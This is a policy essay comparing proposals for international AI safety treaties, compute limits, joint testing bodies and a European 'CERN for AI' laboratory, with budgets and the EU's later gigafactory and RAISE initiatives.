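Researchers who want a treaty generally give three reasons for preferring it to national laws, according to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025). The supply chain for AI chips crosses many borders, so checking compliance requires several countries to cooperate. Harm from AI would also cross borders, and states that compete without an agreement may neglect safety. Most of the proposals in the review start from a limit on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The suggested limits range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations.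 OpenAI used about 3 × 10^23 operations to train GPT-3 in 2020, and outside estimates for GPT-4 are around 2 × 10^25.

Some proposals only regulate models above the limit. Others add a higher threshold, above which only a joint international laboratory may build models. Bilge's own draft, the Treaty on Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cooperation (TAISC), gives this role to a Joint AI Safety Laboratory. The plan for MAGIC, the worldwide AI monopoly, has a similar structure. Duncan Cass-Beggs and others propose an "international joint AI lab" for models above a tolerable level of risk, which they define by the dangers a model poses rather than by a number of operations.

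In contrast, Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, would have member states ban the most powerful systems and negotiate an agency that both enforces the ban and does research. A more detailed draft appeared online in 2025 as a companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its title is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, and its writers warn that they are not policymakers, have little knowledge of international law, and chose many of the numbers by guesswork. The three drafts differ most in who may exceed the limit and who would do the safety research:

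| Draft treaty | Limit on training | Who may exceed it | Who does safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAISC (2023) | 10^23 operations | The Joint AI Safety Laboratory, up to 2.5 × 10^25 | The same laboratory |
| Miotti's draft (2023) | 10^24 operations, with regulation from 10^21 | Nobody, while the moratorium lasts | The enforcement agency |
| Draft accompanying the book (2025) | 10^24 operations, or 10^23 for further training of an existing model | Projects with an exemption from the agency's council | Projects financed by voluntary contributions |

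The TAISC draft shows how its lead author understood the CERN for AI safety that his open letter requested. The proposed laboratory would be the only place in the world allowed to train models between roughly the scale of GPT-3 and that of GPT-4, and nobody could train anything larger. It would also do research on safety and "the alignment problem". The laboratory would therefore do joint development as well as safety research, though it could not race very far ahead. How well it fits the definition used here depends on whether its models would serve mainly as objects of study or as products.

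The 2025 draft describes the agency in more detail than the research. The agency, called the International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA), would have a conference in which each member state has one vote and a council of 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. *Article III* would require member states to fund its regular budget through contributions based on the UN scale. They could also contribute voluntarily to research on alignment and interpretability, to test facilities, and to joint activities loosely modeled on the IAEA's network of nuclear security support centres. The secretariat would start with seven divisions, including two that deal with AI chips and one that controls research. None would do alignment research, although the director-general could add a division for it.

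Voluntary contributions are a strange way to finance research that might eventually make the ban unnecessary. Each state would be tempted to let others contribute, while the inspectors would have a guaranteed budget. One possible defence is that the draft's first purpose is to prevent superintelligence, which it defines as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. States that share this fear could reasonably secure the money for inspections first. They would still need to explain why a small share of the compulsory budget could not go to research.

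Scholefield and colleagues also propose their own treaty, which would set a compute threshold and require audits of each model above it and of the developer's security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Companies would still build the models, and the central role would go to institutes that mostly exist already.

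Others in the review doubt that states will ratify any such treaty soon. They would rather strengthen existing organisations and agree on voluntary standards. A framework convention is a possible compromise, because states sign general commitments first and negotiate the details in later protocols. Cass-Beggs and others list nine possible protocols for one. States could in principle start with a protocol on joint research and leave the harder negotiation over limits until later, but researchers would then lack the extra time that limits are supposed to provide.

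### Why research and limits might need each other

The argument for combining the two starts from Ian Hogarth's view, cited by Miotti, that AI capabilities have advanced much faster than safety research. If nobody can show that the next generation of models will be controllable, a limit on training gives researchers time to catch up. But the drawbacks of a limit grow with time, because people miss out on whatever benefits stronger models would have brought, and every improvement in algorithms makes it easier to build a dangerous model below the limit. States will be reluctant to accept those drawbacks indefinitely. Alignment research may eventually allow them to relax the limit by showing that somebody can build a stronger model safely.

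Verification research would help at an earlier stage, by making the limit more credible. A state that cannot tell whether its rivals are obeying the limit has a reason to cheat or to refuse to sign. Alignment research could then make the limit temporary. The Venice scientists wanted to fund both kinds of research, while "Pacing the Frontier" is mostly about the tools for controlling the pace.

Under Miotti's draft, the agency would study how to control very powerful AI, and the moratorium could end if the agency acquired "compelling evidence" that it could safely build and deploy AI at or above the human level. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 statement on superintelligence, which had over 50,000 signatories when the AI Safety Newsletter covered it, similarly calls for a prohibition on development until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, along with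 strong public support. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) also proposes a halt until development can proceed without catastrophic risks.

These conditions assign the decision to different groups. Miotti's agency would enforce the moratorium, do the research, and judge whether its own research was good enough to end the moratorium. It would know the evidence better than anyone, but outsiders might suspect it of wanting to keep its powers or to build the systems it had studied. The Future of Life Institute's condition reduces that problem by requiring agreement among scientists generally, but a lasting disagreement would keep the prohibition in place.

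It is also unclear what evidence would be sufficient. Scholefield and colleagues report that the science of evaluations is still immature and that the UK's AI safety institute does not think evaluations can certify a system as safe. They also cite Luca Righetti's observation that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous. Tests can therefore help show that a model is too weak to cause a particular harm, but they are much less useful for showing that a highly capable model that could cause harm will not do so.

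Lifting a limit on human-level AI would require the second kind of evidence. Marie Buhl and others, also cited in the review, expect developers to argue for safety at first by showing that their models lack certain abilities, and say they may later use mathematical models and formal proofs. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil would prefer developers to prove that they understand how a system reaches its conclusions, but accept that developers cannot yet fully do this. If research never produces such evidence, a limit accepted as temporary would become permanent. Some supporters of a ban would accept this, but a government that joined in the hope of using stronger AI later might withdraw.

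Researchers may also need models that the treaty forbids. If some forms of deception appear only in systems more capable than those allowed, a laboratory that obeys the limit could spend years on the wrong problems. TAISC would let its laboratory train larger models than anyone else, but this would make the laboratory a developer. Under the 2025 draft, two thirds of ISIA's council could approve exceptions, including training runs above the limit, for activities such as safety evaluations. Researchers could also train an existing model further, using up to 10^23 operations, but would have to report any run above 10^22 in advance.

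The same draft requires any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips to be in a facility monitored by ISIA. Sixteen of those chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a well-funded university group could easily exceed the limit. A group that did so could still do safety research, but only in a declared facility open to inspection.

### When a safety finding makes models stronger

The argument is hardest to apply to a finding that makes models both safer and more capable. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements guide a model's training. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind helped develop the method partly to make AI systems follow human intentions. It later helped turn language models that merely continued a text into useful assistants such as ChatGPT.

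If researchers financed through ISIA found a new training method of this kind, models trained with it might be more honest about what they do not know and also solve harder problems with the same computing power. Under *Article VIII* of the 2025 draft, improvements to the methods used to create frontier models count as restricted research if they would increase the models' capabilities or make AI development more efficient, whatever the researchers intended. The definition of these methods includes training after the initial phase, so it would cover the new method.

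ISIA's Research Controls division would then have to classify the work as controlled or banned. Controlled work could continue, but the researchers' government would have to monitor it and make it available to the division for review. Member states would have to stop banned work, and nobody in those states could fund, teach or publish it. An interpretability study would usually be easier to classify, since reading a model's internal activity does not improve the model. But if the study showed which training data a model could do without, developers could use the result to train stronger models more cheaply, and the division would face the same choice.

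A ban could suppress some of the knowledge needed to end the limit. It might also fail to contain the danger, since the researchers would still know what they had found and others could discover it independently. If the work continued instead and the method spread, developers could build more capable models without exceeding the limit. ISIA could then lower the limit, which the director-general could do immediately for thirty days if waiting would pose a security risk. Successful safety research could therefore lead to a stricter limit, at least for a while, though it could still help to end the limit later if it showed that stronger models were controllable.

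TAISC's laboratory might handle such a finding more easily. It could apply the method to its own models and keep it secret, much as MAGIC's designers intended to vet research before releasing it. But the scientists at Ditchley Park wanted advances in safety "shared widely", and LAION wanted its laboratories to publish their safety research. A laboratory that kept every ambiguous result to itself would do less for researchers elsewhere, and outsiders would struggle to check whether it was withholding a result for safety or for its members' advantage.

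The same problem affects the Venice proposal that states keep cooperation on AI safety separate from their competition over capabilities. A new training method shared as safety research could become part of that competition as soon as a rival used it. Much verification research avoids this problem, because tamper-evident seals for chips and ways to confirm a test result without revealing the model do not make any model more capable. States could begin funding this research jointly while still arguing about which alignment research to share.

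## Designs for an international body that studies AI risks and tests models

Several designs propose a joint body that would not develop training methods, so its members would have fewer results to quarrel over. The body would mainly produce knowledge about risks, which regulators could use to write rules or to decide whether a company may release a model.

If testers found that a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice when people describe their symptoms in slang, a regulator could bar it from medical apps at once, even if nobody knew how to correct the fault. Research on safety methods might produce a training method that corrects the fault, but this would help patients only after developers adopted it. Testing and research on safety methods overlap, because developers need good tests to tell whether a new method has worked, but they call for different relations with the companies. Ho and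 colleagues doubted that it was worth drawing safety researchers away from frontier developers to staff an AI Safety Project. A body that advises regulators has a better reason to employ its own people, because the public may distrust an evaluation by someone who works for the model's developer.

### A cycle of research and regulation

The law professor Kevin Frazier made a detailed case for such a body in *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation* (2024), a paper for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. He describes a "research-regulation cycle" in which researchers study the risks of a new technology and turn their findings into recommendations that policymakers can understand. Regulators then put the recommendations into law and pay for more research on whatever remains unclear. Frazier thinks governments have mostly done this in the wrong order, regulating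 AI before funding much research on its risks. Putting research before regulation would suit an AI developer such as Meta, which helped fund the series in which the paper appeared. According to a note in the paper, Meta had no say over topics or editing.

Frazier cites car safety in the United States as an example of a working cycle. Insurers and local governments collect information on accidents and send it to a federal agency and to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, where a core group of fewer than ten engineers and scientists runs the crash tests. Engineers design the tests around the weaknesses accidents reveal. Regulators then tighten the safety standards, and the next generation of cars faces harder tests. For decades this cycle did not exist, and regulators worked from accident reports that often left out the cause. Insurers began to pay for better information once they realised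 safer cars would mean fewer claims.

The comparison with car crash testing is helpful, but crash testers can buy a car from a dealer and do what they like with it, while someone who buys API access to an AI model can only send it questions. Car safety research also followed harm, so its history illustrates how the cycle works better than it shows that anyone can start one before accidents happen.

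*A CERN for AI is a distraction*, the LessWrong post that favours red lines and inspections, recommends the opposite order, with political agreement first and technical work second. It points out that the European Union passed its AI Act before defining every technical threshold, and that groups of experts are now working those out with the EU's AI Office. The political agreement gave that work a purpose. Frazier worries that early rules may be badly aimed and hard to change. Both could be right about different risks. A legislature can ban AI-run nuclear launches without further study, but it would struggle to set a sensible limit on a chatbot's knowledge of chemistry that way.

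### Why the body should be international

According to Frazier, risk research needs money, expertise and independence, and no single country or state can supply enough of them. He contrasts the billions Meta planned to spend on AI chips with $140 million of US public funding for six AI projects, only some of which concerned risks. He also notes that good researchers live in many countries and that US law restricts federal hiring of foreigners. A national body might also have to serve national ambitions. The task force that planned a shared computing resource for American researchers wrote of maintaining "American dominance" in AI. A similar plan in California would have accepted private donations, and donors could have attached conditions.

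Frazier also cites the Superconducting Super Collider, an American particle accelerator. The House of Representatives voted in 1992 to stop funding it, while CERN was working on a similar collider for about an eighth of the cost. He concludes that even a very rich country may not keep paying for research that brings no early profit.

The cost argument is the weaker part of this case. Meta buys most of its chips to train and run models, and testing a model someone else has trained takes far less computing power. Several governments have since opened institutes that do such tests on national budgets. The independence argument is stronger, because a Chinese or Indian regulator has little reason to trust a finding by an American agency with orders to keep America ahead. An international body's member states would still have their own ambitions, but no single state would write its instructions.

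### What Frazier takes from CERN and the climate panel

CERN's founders wrote a narrow mission into its convention, and Frazier would do the same by excluding commercial research from the start. He also admires the members' willingness to contribute money that CERN might not spend in their own countries. Several members eventually closed their national physics laboratories and moved the resources to Geneva. He doubts that governments would do this for AI, which they treat as a source of national power. South Korea aimed to be among the top three AI countries by 2027, and the United States was restricting China's access to advanced chips. US rules keep citizens of even a close ally such as Japan out of sensitive research.

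CERN's members also knew what they wanted to study, whereas an AI body would first have to decide whether to only test models that companies submit or also develop ways to reduce the risks. Frazier leaves this open, but warns that members may become less willing to take part each time the mission grows. His design therefore favours research for regulators but doesn't rule out research on methods for reducing risks.

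Frazier considers the IPCC easier to imitate, because it needs no machines and its experts don't have to relocate. Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, who summarise the published science and send out drafts for comment. For one volume of the fifth assessment, 659 experts reviewed the first draft, and 800 experts and 26 governments commented on the second. Governments can therefore challenge a report before they have to act on it. Frazier thinks this makes them more likely to accept the result, even if the search for consensus softens some findings.

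Other features of the IPCC serve him as a warning. It depends on voluntary contributions from about 25 countries, and in 2017 the United States withdrew $2 million, nearly half of the annual budget. Its authors are volunteers, some of whom call the work unsustainable, and a full assessment takes six or seven years. AI experts have better-paid ways to spend their time, and a report on models that are six years old would be useless to a regulator. Frazier's recommendations follow from this:

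- money for recruiting and keeping experts, and for the equipment needed to check the latest research
- continuing contributions from a wide group of supporters, so that the loss of one does not cripple the work
- a founding document that protects researchers from commercial and political pressure, with one vote for each member as a possible safeguard
- members and experts from all over the world, with some of the budget going to regional research centres where expertise is scarce

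Broad consensus and speed are hard to combine. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) suggested two processes. The United Nations would lead one like the IPCC's, which would involve governments and take several years per cycle. In the other, independent scientists would assess the risks of advanced AI every year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) resembles the second. Staff at the UK's AI Security Institute and the Quebec institute Mila provide its secretariat, and its chair has ultimate responsibility for the text. It carries a disclaimer that it does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it. This arrangement lets the report be produced faster than the IPCC's, but a government that dislikes a finding can say it never agreed to it.

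Frazier's argument has a gap, because the cost of computing power and data is one of his main reasons for an international body, but the panel he finds most feasible would need comparatively little of either. He says the choice between the two designs matters less for now than giving risk research more attention. Only the design with its own laboratory would be an international AI safety research project.

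### A consortium that chooses the testers

Frazier also co-wrote an earlier plan that deals with the testing itself. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues, 2023) addresses harm to whole nations or to large systems such as finance and supply chains. The harm could come from a weapon, widespread human rights violations or economic damage. Crashes of self-driving cars would normally fall outside its scope because they would not be widespread enough.

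The authors gave a non-exhaustive list of six outside organisations publicly known to evaluate frontier models for such risks in September 2023. Of the established ones, they thought only the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, had a strong record of objective work. The others that tested for these risks had close ties to the developers. More testers alone would not solve the problem, since a developer free to choose among them could hire the most lenient.

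Under the plan, a developer would apply to the consortium before training an advanced model. The consortium would classify the model, mainly by the scale of its training. Testers would probe a frontier model throughout its training for dangerous abilities that nobody had predicted. A "fringe" model, advanced but no longer at the limit of what is possible, would face equally strict tests but not this open-ended search. Testers would already have learned what to look for from earlier models of that size.

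The consortium would assign testing to organisations certified for particular risks, and each would recommend approving or rejecting the model. If one of them found a dangerous ability, the consortium would alert other testers and developers, much as security researchers share newly discovered software flaws. It would also coordinate a response, such as a pause by all developers on models likely to have the same ability while the consortium updated its testing standards. It would limit the number of certificates for each risk so that testers competed on quality, and fix prices so that no serious risk went untested. According to the proposal, fixed prices might require an exception from US antitrust law.

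Developers and outside evaluators would both belong to the consortium, but members with a conflict of interest could have a passive role, with no part in making decisions or writing standards. The consortium would advise governments on testing, and governments could require a certified evaluation before a company releases a model.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues do not settle who would pay for the consortium. Testers could charge developers and pass on part of the fee, but the consortium would then depend on money from the companies it watches. Governments could fund it instead, but they might threaten cuts to influence it. Another option is to copy CERN's funding arrangement, and they report that attempts by CERN's larger contributors to gain extra influence have mostly failed. Relying on fees would make the consortium more like an industry standards organisation. If states paid for it jointly,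 its research on testing methods would make it, at least in part, an international AI safety research project.

The consortium's main weakness is that it would depend on developers' consent. Researchers at Google DeepMind had argued that developers are best placed to test what their own models can do, partly because outsiders will not know about new components inside them. Gruetzemacher and colleagues reply that the IAEA inspects sensitive nuclear facilities despite similar difficulties. But states admit those inspectors under treaties, and the consortium would have no treaty behind it unless governments provided one. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also fear that it could become a lobby for its members or a standards body whose standards nobody follows. They would accept starting with a few evaluators and one willing developer.

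### A broker for access to models

Elliot Jones's essay for Chatham House on a "CERN for AI" appeared in June 2024 in *Artificial intelligence and the challenge for global governance*, a collection edited by Alex Krasodomski (Krasodomski, Gwagwa and colleagues, 2024). Jones examines a body that would coordinate international safety research, and is less sure than Frazier that anyone should build one.

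The body would need data centres, fast networks and laboratories designed for AI. Jones expects building these to take time and money, but less time than CERN's collider, because a data centre can grow by adding chips. Researchers would need the models, the data companies trained them on, and material on how they work. The researchers could produce shared tests of reliability, tools for auditors, and datasets for detecting harmful biases.

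Chatham House also suggests, in an idea the other two designs do not develop, that an international body might be able to "broker access" to models from several companies and compare their safety in ways that no single company could. A company can test its own model thoroughly but sees little of its competitors' work. If one body tested all the models under the same conditions, a regulator could learn whether a fault was limited to one product or common to the industry. Treaty status like CERN's would help protect the body from political pressure. It would not oblige companies to cooperate, and Jones doubts how much their voluntary promises of access will mean without regulation. Aircraft makers, by contrast, have to share information to meet safety requirements.

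Jones's main objection to a purely technical body is that some harms appear only when people use a model. For instance, a chatbot that passes every test of accuracy may still do harm when a school uses it to replace a counsellor. Technical fixes could also distract governments from regulation and public debate. Jones would therefore include from the outset researchers who study social effects, but is not confident that this would be enough.

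Frazier's definition of risk research includes social and economic consequences, and the consortium would cover them as well. But the crash testers in Frazier's example had reports of what happened on the road. Researchers who study a model in a laboratory would need similar reports from the schools, hospitals and employers that use it, which access to the model will not provide. The objection is a good reason to collect such reports, but it is a weaker argument against laboratory tests of abilities that are dangerous in almost anyone's hands.

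### A model suspected of helping with biological weapons

Suppose a company is about to release a model, and a biologist with early access reports that it corrected mistakes in a plan for making a virus more contagious. Regulators would want to know whether the model helps an amateur much more than textbooks and search engines do. Each of the three designs implies a different response, though none includes a worked example like this.

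A panel of the kind Frazier prefers would gather existing studies and ask experts how much such models help with biological weapons. The company would have to provide little beyond its own test results, and the panel would probably report long after the model's release. National regulators could then require biological tests for later models. A body with its own laboratory could examine the suspect model directly, but only if the company provided a version without safeguards. Frazier expects an international body to publish its methods and findings more freely than a national one would, but in this case it would have to withhold some of them, because a full account of what the model got right could help someone make a weapon.

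The consortium could act sooner, since it would already have been following the model's training. It would send in an organisation certified for biological risks, perhaps RAND, which was already studying them in 2023. The company would have to give the testers access during training, probably pay for their work, and delay the release if they recommended rejection. Other developers would receive a warning and might pause similar models. They would act on the finding first, and a government could enforce the decision only if its law required a certified evaluation before release. A company that had never joined the consortium could ignore the procedure.

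The broker in Jones's essay could give the same biological tasks to the suspect model and its main competitors. If only the suspect model helped, its maker would have a problem to fix, but if all of them did, governments might consider controls on the sale of synthetic DNA instead. Researchers could also search the training data for the source of the knowledge, provided the company let them see it. The broker could not stop the model's release, and Jones leaves harmful misuse to national and local regulation. The broker would also depend most on the suspect model's maker, which would have the strongest reason to refuse and might try to delay the comparison until after the launch, while competitors might welcome it.

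## The European proposal for a laboratory for trustworthy AI, and its budget

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, wants Europe to build a laboratory that trains its own AI models. Frazier's panel, Gruetzemacher's consortium and Jones's broker would all depend on companies for models to study. CFG published its plan in September 2024 and a longer blueprint in early 2025. Its proposal has the most detailed budget of all those for a "CERN for AI".

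The laboratory's mission would be to "pioneer the science of trustworthy general-purpose AI" and to speed up applications that benefit society. Pataki and colleagues regard trustworthy AI as an unsolved scientific problem, so any approach ambitious enough to solve it could fail. They think companies mostly copy each other's methods and would therefore fail together. The European laboratory would run three to ten research programmes at once, each betting on a different idea. They give four examples:

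- neurosymbolic systems, which combine a neural network with explicit logical rules to make its reasoning more reliable
- systems with a mathematical proof that they will stay within set limits
- "bounded" systems that imitate human reasoning, so that people can predict what they will do
- mechanistic interpretability, the search for patterns inside a trained model that explain its behaviour

Anthropic demonstrated the last idea by strengthening one such pattern in its model Claude, which then steered every conversation towards the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers hope to use the same technique to make a model more honest. Pataki and colleagues think further progress will take a lot of computing power, which few universities can afford.

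### What €30–35 billion would buy

The estimate covers three years and comes to €31.5 billion, within a stated range of €30–35 billion:

| Item | Cost | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 Nvidia GB200 units, each with two AI chips | €13 billion | €65,000 per unit |
| Buildings, cooling and power equipment | €6.5 billion | 470 megawatts at €14 million each |
| Connections between the chips | €5 billion | A mark-up on the price of the chips |
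| Staff | €4.5 billion | 3,000 people at €500,000 a year |
| Electricity | €1.5 billion | €0.07 per kilowatt-hour |
| Maintenance and administration | €1 billion | A lump sum |

More than three quarters of the money would go on data centres and their contents. Some of the figures are rough. The assumptions about electricity, for instance, imply a cost of less than €1 billion, but this hardly affects the total.

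Pataki and colleagues chose 200,000 chips so that the laboratory could compete with the leading companies by 2026. They give three reasons for wanting so many: AI models have tended to improve with more computing power, whatever their design; good researchers go where they can test ideas at a large scale; and several programmes running at once need more chips than one. If the research failed, the laboratory could still rent the chips to companies and universities.

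The laboratory would run short of money soon after its three-year budget ended. CFG puts the average life of an AI chip at four years and wants research programmes to last five to seven, so the laboratory would have to replace its most expensive equipment while its first programmes were still running. CFG acknowledges that the initial money cannot sustain the laboratory indefinitely and suggests following CERN, whose members make commitments for several years at a time.

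The researchers would mostly work in one "talent hub", in a city with good transport and an existing AI community. The chips would go to one to five computing hubs, chosen for their space and clean electricity. Chips exchange data constantly while they train a large model, so training becomes inefficient if governments spread the chips across every member country. Researchers can work far from the chips, as many in the United States already do, living in California and using data centres in Arizona.

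### Programme directors and security levels

CFG takes its management model from ARPA, the US defence research agency now called DARPA, which financed the forerunner of the internet. Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, recommended this model in his 2024 report on European competitiveness. ARPA gives a programme director a difficult goal, a fixed number of years and wide freedom over hiring and grants. Many programmes fail, and CFG would accept a success rate of only about one in ten if the successes were important enough.

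Under CFG's proposal, a researcher who wanted to test whether a model's written reasoning matches the computations that produce its answer would have three months to plan the work with a panel of outside experts. If the laboratory's leaders approved the plan, she could give grants to university groups across Europe, with reviews at agreed points. If the programme were instead building an AI system to defend computer networks, CFG would place it with a permanent team in a secure building, because attackers could also use the results.

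The security levels come from a RAND Corporation scale that runs from SL1, which is enough to stop amateurs, to SL5, which might stop the most determined operations of the best-equipped states. Most research would take place at SL1 or SL2. The upper tier, at SL3 or SL4, would hold the most capable models, sensitive defence work and a unit that assesses AI risks and passes warnings to governments. That unit would be independent of regulators so that companies could report incidents without fear of a penalty. Staff in the upper tier would have restricted access to model weights and would occasionally undergo integrity tests. Pataki and colleagues expect that the laboratory may later need SL5.

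The proposal places interpretability research in the lower tier, which would make it easy to share. But a university group in that tier could not freely examine the laboratory's most capable models, which would be in the upper tier. This might keep outside safety researchers from the systems they most need to study.

A board of political representatives would appoint the executive director and approve major decisions to train or release larger models. Unlike at CERN, a country's vote could depend partly on how much it had invested. Two independent boards would advise, one on whether the laboratory was keeping to its mission and the other on scaling and deployment. Companies could advise but not vote.

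CFG recommends setting up the laboratory as a Joint Undertaking, a type of EU body that combines public and private money and can include countries outside the Union. It rejects a treaty organisation like CERN as too slow to set up. EuroHPC, the Joint Undertaking that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, began work ten months after the Commission proposed it. However, it had recruited only 36 staff by the end of 2023, partly because specialists were hard to find, and the laboratory could need 3,000 people.

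### Who would pay and who could join

The laboratory's budget of over €10 billion a year would be close to that of Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme. Pataki and colleagues think the EU cannot simply move that much from existing funds. It could borrow jointly, as it did during the pandemic, but the laboratory would then have to be designed to pay for itself. Otherwise the Commission, national governments and companies could share the cost. Companies could provide a large part of the money, whereas CERN is funded mainly by its member states. Pataki and colleagues propose screening company funding rigorously, because some companies might want to sacrifice trustworthiness for speed.

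Later income would come from licensing models, renting out spare chips and running programmes for companies in exchange for some of the intellectual property. The laboratory would at first publish the weights of its models. As models became more dangerous, it would license the weights only to approved firms, and eventually it might keep the weights private and sell access to the models itself. CFG expects this last stage to bring in more than the research programmes cost.

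The first report describes a European project that could admit countries outside the EU later. The second report proposes including the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Canada among the founders, since all three have strong AI research and could contribute money. Full members would vote and have access to the upper security tier. Partial members would pay less and take part only in less sensitive work. Members could suspend or expel a country that passed on restricted technology.

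### A safety project inside a developer

CFG's laboratory as a whole is joint development by the definition used here. Its blueprint requires a laboratory that can "one day responsibly push the envelope of AI capabilities" on the world's most advanced systems, even if it does not start there. The laboratory would train models for firms to build products on, as well as to learn about them. Unlike MAGIC, it would leave everyone else free to develop AI too.

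The laboratory's foundational research, which would receive at least a quarter of the spending on computing and staff, is the part most like an international AI safety research project. A quarter of the whole budget would be nearly €8 billion over three years, about twice as much per year as CERN's members contribute. The share for safety is hard to state exactly. Some safety work would fall outside the foundational research, such as designing chips that help inspectors verify how people use them, and a few foundational programmes would aim to make models reason better, which could make them more capable as well as more reliable.

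The laboratory's work would also depend on what companies release. If open-weight models kept pace with the best closed ones, Pataki and colleagues propose that the laboratory spend more on studying and improving those models and less on building its own. If the next models were too dangerous to release openly, the laboratory would have to develop closed models itself, and so would most resemble a frontier developer when AI was becoming more dangerous.

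The best reason for combining the two kinds of work is that a trustworthy system might need a different design from today's models. A method that works in a small experiment may fail at a larger scale. A company already selling a successful product has little reason to test this, and a laboratory that only tested other people's models would be unable to. Pataki and colleagues also argue that society benefits from a safer system only if people use it, so the European model would have to be good enough to compete. Its success could then push other developers to raise their standards. Pataki and colleagues add that companies' growing secrecy shuts out independent researchers, a problem that a laboratory with its own models would largely avoid.

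The main objection is that commercial or political pressure could push safety aside, and the reports contain evidence for it. Pataki and colleagues describe how OpenAI failed to give its Superalignment team, which worked on controlling future AI systems, the computing power it had publicly promised, because the company considered work on capabilities more urgent. They blame competition for such failures, yet the laboratory they propose would be trying to catch up with the same competitors. In the think tank's press release, *How the “CERN for AI” idea could become Europe’s path* (2024), Pataki called the laboratory perhaps the EU's last chance to catch up.

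A public laboratory would have no shareholders, but its member states would have invested billions, partly to strengthen their economies. CFG wants the laboratory to improve European competitiveness "from day one". CFG also expects money to shift towards quick successes unless the rules prevent this, so it proposes the minimum of a quarter for foundational programmes. A written rule with public audits would be harder to break than OpenAI's promise. However, the laboratory's leaders could meet the minimum by choosing foundational programmes that also improved their products, and the board responsible for the mission could only advise against this. A separate safety budget that the leaders could not redirect would answer the objection better. Governments that doubted even this could finance only the foundational programmes and use open-weight models, but they would learn less about whether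 new designs work at full scale.

### What the Commission did with the phrase

Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, took up the comparison with CERN in her political guidelines of July 2024. She promised to propose a European AI Research Council that would pool the EU's resources. She spoke of making Europe "a global leader in AI innovation" and did not give safety as the reason for the proposal.

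The Commission's chief scientific advisers had recommended a different institution that April, a European Distributed Institute for AI in Science. It would give researchers in many fields computing power, data and expert help. A chemist might use it to predict the properties of a new material without doing research on AI itself. Reddel and Pataki, in *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, argued that earlier proposals had focused too narrowly on such uses. They wanted an institute that could produce world-leading models.

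The Commission has since paid for data centres and a network of researchers, but has not founded CFG's laboratory. In February 2025 von der Leyen told the AI Action Summit in Paris that she wanted to "replicate the success of CERN". She announced InvestAI, a plan to raise €200 billion, mostly from private investors. The plan set aside €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training and running AI models.

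In July 2026 the Commission invited bids for up to seven AI gigafactories, as reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026). The total investment should exceed €30 billion, according to Tiền Phong's *7 siêu nhà máy AI trị giá hơn 30 tỷ euro*, a Vietnamese summary of European reports. The EU and national governments would provide up to €10 billion and private investors at least €20 billion. The Commission could then commit only about €1 billion of its half of the public money, because member states were still negotiating the next long-term budget. It hoped the first sites would be working by mid-2028.

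This is roughly the sum CFG asked for, but it would go towards gigafactories that private consortia would run as businesses, paying all the operating costs. Governments would receive computing time in proportion to their contributions. They could give that time to safety researchers, but also to companies or public services, and nobody would direct a common research programme. The latest proposals for Europe also concentrate on capacity. *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner say Europe has one* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a strategy, from a group that includes the economist Philippe Aghion and former commissioner Margrethe Vestager, that aims for 15 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity by 2030.

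### The Swiss question

Switzerland, where CERN is based, could not count on a place in the scheme, because the Commission regarded its reference to CERN as symbolic and the scheme as normally meant for EU countries. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe’s ‘CERN for AI’* also found the Swiss government hesitant. The government was generally open to cooperation but was not in concrete discussions about joining or hosting a centre.

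Switzerland could offer two strong technical universities and one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and its universities had regained access to European research programmes in January 2025. But the EU keeps non-members out of some projects it considers strategic, such as those in cybersecurity. Andrea Rizzoli, who directs an AI institute in Lugano, feared it might treat AI the same way, and told Swissinfo that the decision would be purely political. Max Reddel of CFG was more optimistic because the Commission had not yet chosen any locations.

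CFG's blueprint and the Commission's plan therefore differed on membership. CFG wanted trusted outsiders to help design the institution, while the Commission mainly wanted to make the EU less dependent on foreign technology, which gives it less reason to share control with non-members. As Ho and colleagues argued, a safety laboratory would have more to gain from a wide membership.

### RAISE and the share for safety

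The Resource for AI Science in Europe (RAISE) is now the European institution that comes closest to the label "CERN for AI". EURAXESS, the EU's portal for researchers, described it in *€100 Million AI in Science Pilot Projects Under Horizon Europe 2026–27* (2025) as a virtual institute envisioned as a "CERN for AI". The Commission launched the pilot in Copenhagen in November 2025. "Virtual" means that researchers stay at their own institutions and cooperate through shared programmes, much as the scientific advisers had suggested.

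The pilot has €107 million, about 0.3% of CFG's budget. According to InfoCom's *Νέα ευρωπαϊκή πρωτοβουλία για την επιτάχυνση των επιστημονικών ανακαλύψεων μέσω ΤΝ* (2025), €75 million of this is for research networks and doctoral training. A separate €600 million from Horizon Europe would pay for reserved time on the gigafactories. The Commission also wants to double Horizon Europe's annual AI spending to more than €3 billion and to expand RAISE under the EU's 2028–2034 budget, as StartupCafe's *UE lansează RAISE, un „institut virtual” de inteligență artificială* reported.

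None of the sums announced at the launch was specifically for safety. The European Commission's *Commission launches ‘Resource for AI Science in Europe’* (2025) gives better cancer treatments and solutions to environmental problems as examples of what RAISE should achieve. One of the first calls for proposals, the Slovenian government's *Thematic Networks of Excellence for AI in Science*, is for laboratories that use AI in materials science.

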